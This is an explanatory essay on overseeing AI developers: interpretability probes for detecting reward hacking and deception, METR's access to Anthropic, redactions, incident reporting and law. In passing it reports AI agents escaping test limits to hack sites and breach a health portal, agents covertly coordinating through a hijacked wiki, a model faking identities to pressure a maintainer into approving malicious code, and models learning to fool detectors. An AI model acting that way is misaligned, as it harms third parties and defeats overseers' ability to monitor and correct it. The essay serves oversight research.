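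### Reading a model's internal activity

Of the replies to the regress argument, only inspecting a model's internals has no real counterpart in an institution. Ann can't look inside Bob's head to see whether he counted. A language model produces long lists of numbers called *activations* as it works, and its developer can record all of them, but it is hard to know what they mean.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried some of their information. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers check important findings by other methods. Both models also start as copies of the model being studied, so shared blind spots are again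 a possible problem.

A simpler tool is a *probe*, a small detector for one pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating and that probes can detect it as it happens. Goodfire sells tools for this kind of work, so an independent test would be useful.

Developers need such tools more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a related decline in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that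 are built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Even a much better interpretability tool could not prove that a model is honest. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* points out that someone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model might still miss deception in the remaining 0.1 per cent.

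Developers will also want to use these readings in training. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* suggests that robust detectors could help make models honest, as well as catch dishonest ones. But a detector that is part of the reward is another source of approval, and training could favour whatever misconduct it misses, as happened with written reasoning. It is unclear how much more reliable internal readings would be under such training. A developer could test this by training against one detector and keeping a second, differently built one out of training. If the first detects less and less cheating while the second detects as much as before, the model has probably learned to satisfy the first detector.

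## Who checks the evaluators of AI companies?

Only an AI company can see whether it keeps a detector out of training. Everyone else sees just the finished model and what the company writes about it. The largest developers have therefore begun to let outsiders examine some of their internal records, and the public has to decide how far to trust those outsiders.

### The chain in late 2026

A developer runs its own tests on a *frontier model*, one of the most capable of its time, before releasing it. The developer may also publish a *risk report* arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An outside evaluator may then review the report. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it free tokens (units of AI use) and access to their models. Governments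 have evaluators too. In Reed and Elmore's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), a written exchange in the British Parliament, a minister says that the country's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before their release.

| Link | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish | Who reviews its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own evaluators | The company | The company | Nearly everything | What the company allows | Outside evaluators, if the company invites them |
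| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's consent | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies tokens | Internal data and staff, but Anthropic can refuse a request | Its conclusions, but Anthropic can remove evidence | Nobody, formally |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | Its own findings, within those agreements | Ministers and Parliament |
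| The European Union's AI Office | Legislators | Taxpayers | Developers' reports, and more on demand | Little that is confidential | The EU's courts |
| Courts | Whoever brings a case | Taxpayers and the parties | Evidence they order the parties to produce | Their judgments | Higher courts |

The company can end the arrangements in the second and third rows by withdrawing its cooperation. Courts and regulators can compel it to answer, but they mostly act after something has gone wrong.

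### From reading reports to reading records

METR's access to Anthropic grew over about a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR warned at the time that its methods would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

The next report, in February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about risk. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. The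 report also relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report differed greatly in how much access the reviewers had. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

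For the other review, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR team interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

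The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. A multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. The main benchmark gave a multiple of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

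*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. METR therefore did not test those models itself and relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already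 have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July.

Anthropic could defend its public wording. If the pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI alone has made research 1.8 times as fast, which is below the twofold threshold. But a reader of the public report could not have known how close to that threshold the company thought it was.

The correction also came late. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covered events only up to 15 July. METR published its review 16 weeks later. If research was moving twice as fast as before, the company had by then made as much progress as it used to make in 32 weeks.

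### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to identify which conclusions depended on the removed material. It described that material in general terms, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

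Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety one, since people who fear that AI is advancing too fast should not want instructions for speeding it up to spread. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a committee of British MPs that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She refused to give the committee the full report, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

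The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, 4 December, in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that will treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument seems right, as long as the committee can keep the material confidential. MPs would need expert help to judge estimates of algorithmic progress, but they could hire an adviser who doesn't depend on Anthropic or METR.

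In September, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, had made a broader case for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks readers should be able to check an evaluator's judgement for themselves. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a careless one, and a company can safely choose a friendly evaluator. Published evidence also lets developers copy each other's safety methods, which competitors find hard to discuss in private.

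METR faced some of the usual pressures on its judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Readers know all this because METR disclosed it, which is a good sign. But a less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet about the job offer, and its report would have looked more independent.

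On 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic gave up any veto and promised to redact only narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

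These terms are narrower than the right to redact anything non-public, which METR described three weeks later. The difference may be because the assessment METR was describing had begun in August. The next assessment should show how narrow the categories are in practice. "Information about model designs" could still cover much of what METR most wants to publish.

Anthropic compared the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Like those examiners, the evaluators have desks and laptops inside the company, but they lack the examiners' legal right to be there, which a bank can't revoke.

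### Incidents that only the company knows about

An evaluator reviewing a risk report at least has a document to examine, but when an AI system does something harmful, outsiders may not know there is anything to look for.

Some incidents have a victim who notices. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of another committee asks the government what rules exist for reporting such incidents and whether they are adequate. METR investigated the breach and published enough evidence that Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can.

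Other incidents stay hidden for longer. OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. The public learned of this in September, but Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier.

Late disclosure matters most when someone else could have acted on the information. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Between June and September, the people running the portal could not check for other damage or warn anyone whose data might be at risk.

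OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A list like this is useful, but not for ranking companies. Suppose one company has ten incidents, notices eight and publishes them all, while another has 40, notices five and publishes two. The first company would look four times as dangerous, even though it had a quarter as many incidents. If journalists and regulators punish companies for publishing longer lists, companies will learn to look less hard for incidents.

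Incidents can happen during an evaluator's own tests. While Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model created fake identities to pressure a volunteer who maintains real software to approve malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. It was reporting on itself, though it also published an account of what happened.

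### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the code agree to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. They choose the outside evaluators themselves, and can go without them if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator without finding one. They must send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, even if they publish only a summary, and report serious incidents within days. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

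California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to explain publicly how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

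These deadlines are much shorter than the time Australia waited, but the Australian breach might not have triggered them. California defines a critical incident mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A developer also reports to the state, not to the owner of the portal that its agent entered.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October 2026. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

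Licensing evaluators would let the government exclude any that were incompetent or too close to their clients, as the PCAOB can bar an audit firm. But nobody yet knows what a competent evaluation of a frontier model involves, so an early licensing exam might test the wrong skills and keep out people with better ideas. A lighter rule could require evaluators to register and disclose their clients, income and job offers, without the government certifying their ability.

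Britain relies on cooperation. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), its Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed questions for the companies, including whether they should be allowed to decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing.

### Auditing as a profession

Miles Brundage, formerly a senior policy researcher at OpenAI, wants frontier AI auditing to become a normal part of the industry. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits and works on standards but does not plan to conduct audits itself. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts with secure access to confidential information should verify developers' safety and security claims and compare the developers' practices with agreed standards.

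The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time with limited inside information. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's conduct, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. METR says its 2025 pilot fell well short of the highest level.

Cost is the weakest objection. METR's assessment took about 28 weeks of one person's work. Four assessments of that size a year at each of six developers would take about 670 weeks, or the work of about 15 full-time people. Deeper audits would take more work, but developers that spend billions on computing could afford many times as much.

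Finding the 15 people is harder. They must understand how frontier models are trained and how tests go wrong, and developers want to hire the same people at much higher salaries than a nonprofit can pay. METR's team member turned Anthropic down, but others will accept. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would ease the shortage a little, because a less experienced team can rerun a test an expert designed.

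Another serious objection is that an evaluator working with every leading developer would hold secrets from all of them, making it a target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them free use of public models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. Making evaluators work on the company's own laptops reduces this risk, but lets the company watch what they look at.

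Cotra's more basic objection is that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify the way auditors check company accounts against detailed accounting rules. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, than certify claims that mean little. AVERI's standards might eventually make the claims precise enough to audit. If the standards are adopted before the measurement methods are developed, though, auditors may end up checking only the paperwork, as Power feared.

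### How far AI is from Gujarat's reform

The Gujarat reform changed who chose the auditor, who paid, who repeated the readings and what the auditor earned for accuracy.

No AI developer has agreed to let somebody else pick its evaluator at random, as Gujarat's factories had to. EU law comes closest, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Random selection would need a pool of interchangeable evaluators, and SecureBio's biologists could not do METR's job. Until the pool is larger, a government agency could choose the evaluator instead of letting the company do so.

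Independent payment for evaluators is partly in place. METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, and taxpayers fund the British institute. But Gujarat's central pool also gave every auditor enough money for proper sampling, whereas METR relies on donations to pay its staff and on companies to volunteer much of its computing. A compulsory levy on developers could fund both the staff and the computing, like the levy American public companies already pay to support the PCAOB.

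Some of what evaluators report would be easy to back-check. A second team could rerun a random tenth of a developer's tests on the same model without knowing the first results, and a large gap would mean that someone had made a mistake or cheated. None of the laws or agreements described here requires this. A back-check would be much less informative about METR's headline figure. METR's own team got answers from 1.1 to 2.9 from the same data, so a second team's answer of 1.4 would not show that the first team had been careless. There is no agreed measurement to repeat for the question people care about most, which is how likely a model is to escape human control.

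Gujarat's bonus for accuracy depended on back-checks, so a similar bonus for AI evaluators could at present cover only results that a second team can repeat. For other results, it would reward evaluators for guessing one another's opinions, as with Ann's food critics. Forecasts offer a partial substitute for back-checks. An evaluator could seal a prediction of what a company's next model will be able to do and earn a bonus a year later if it was right. A regulator could hold the sealed copy so that the company couldn't remove the forecast, as Anthropic removed forecasts and other details from METR's report.
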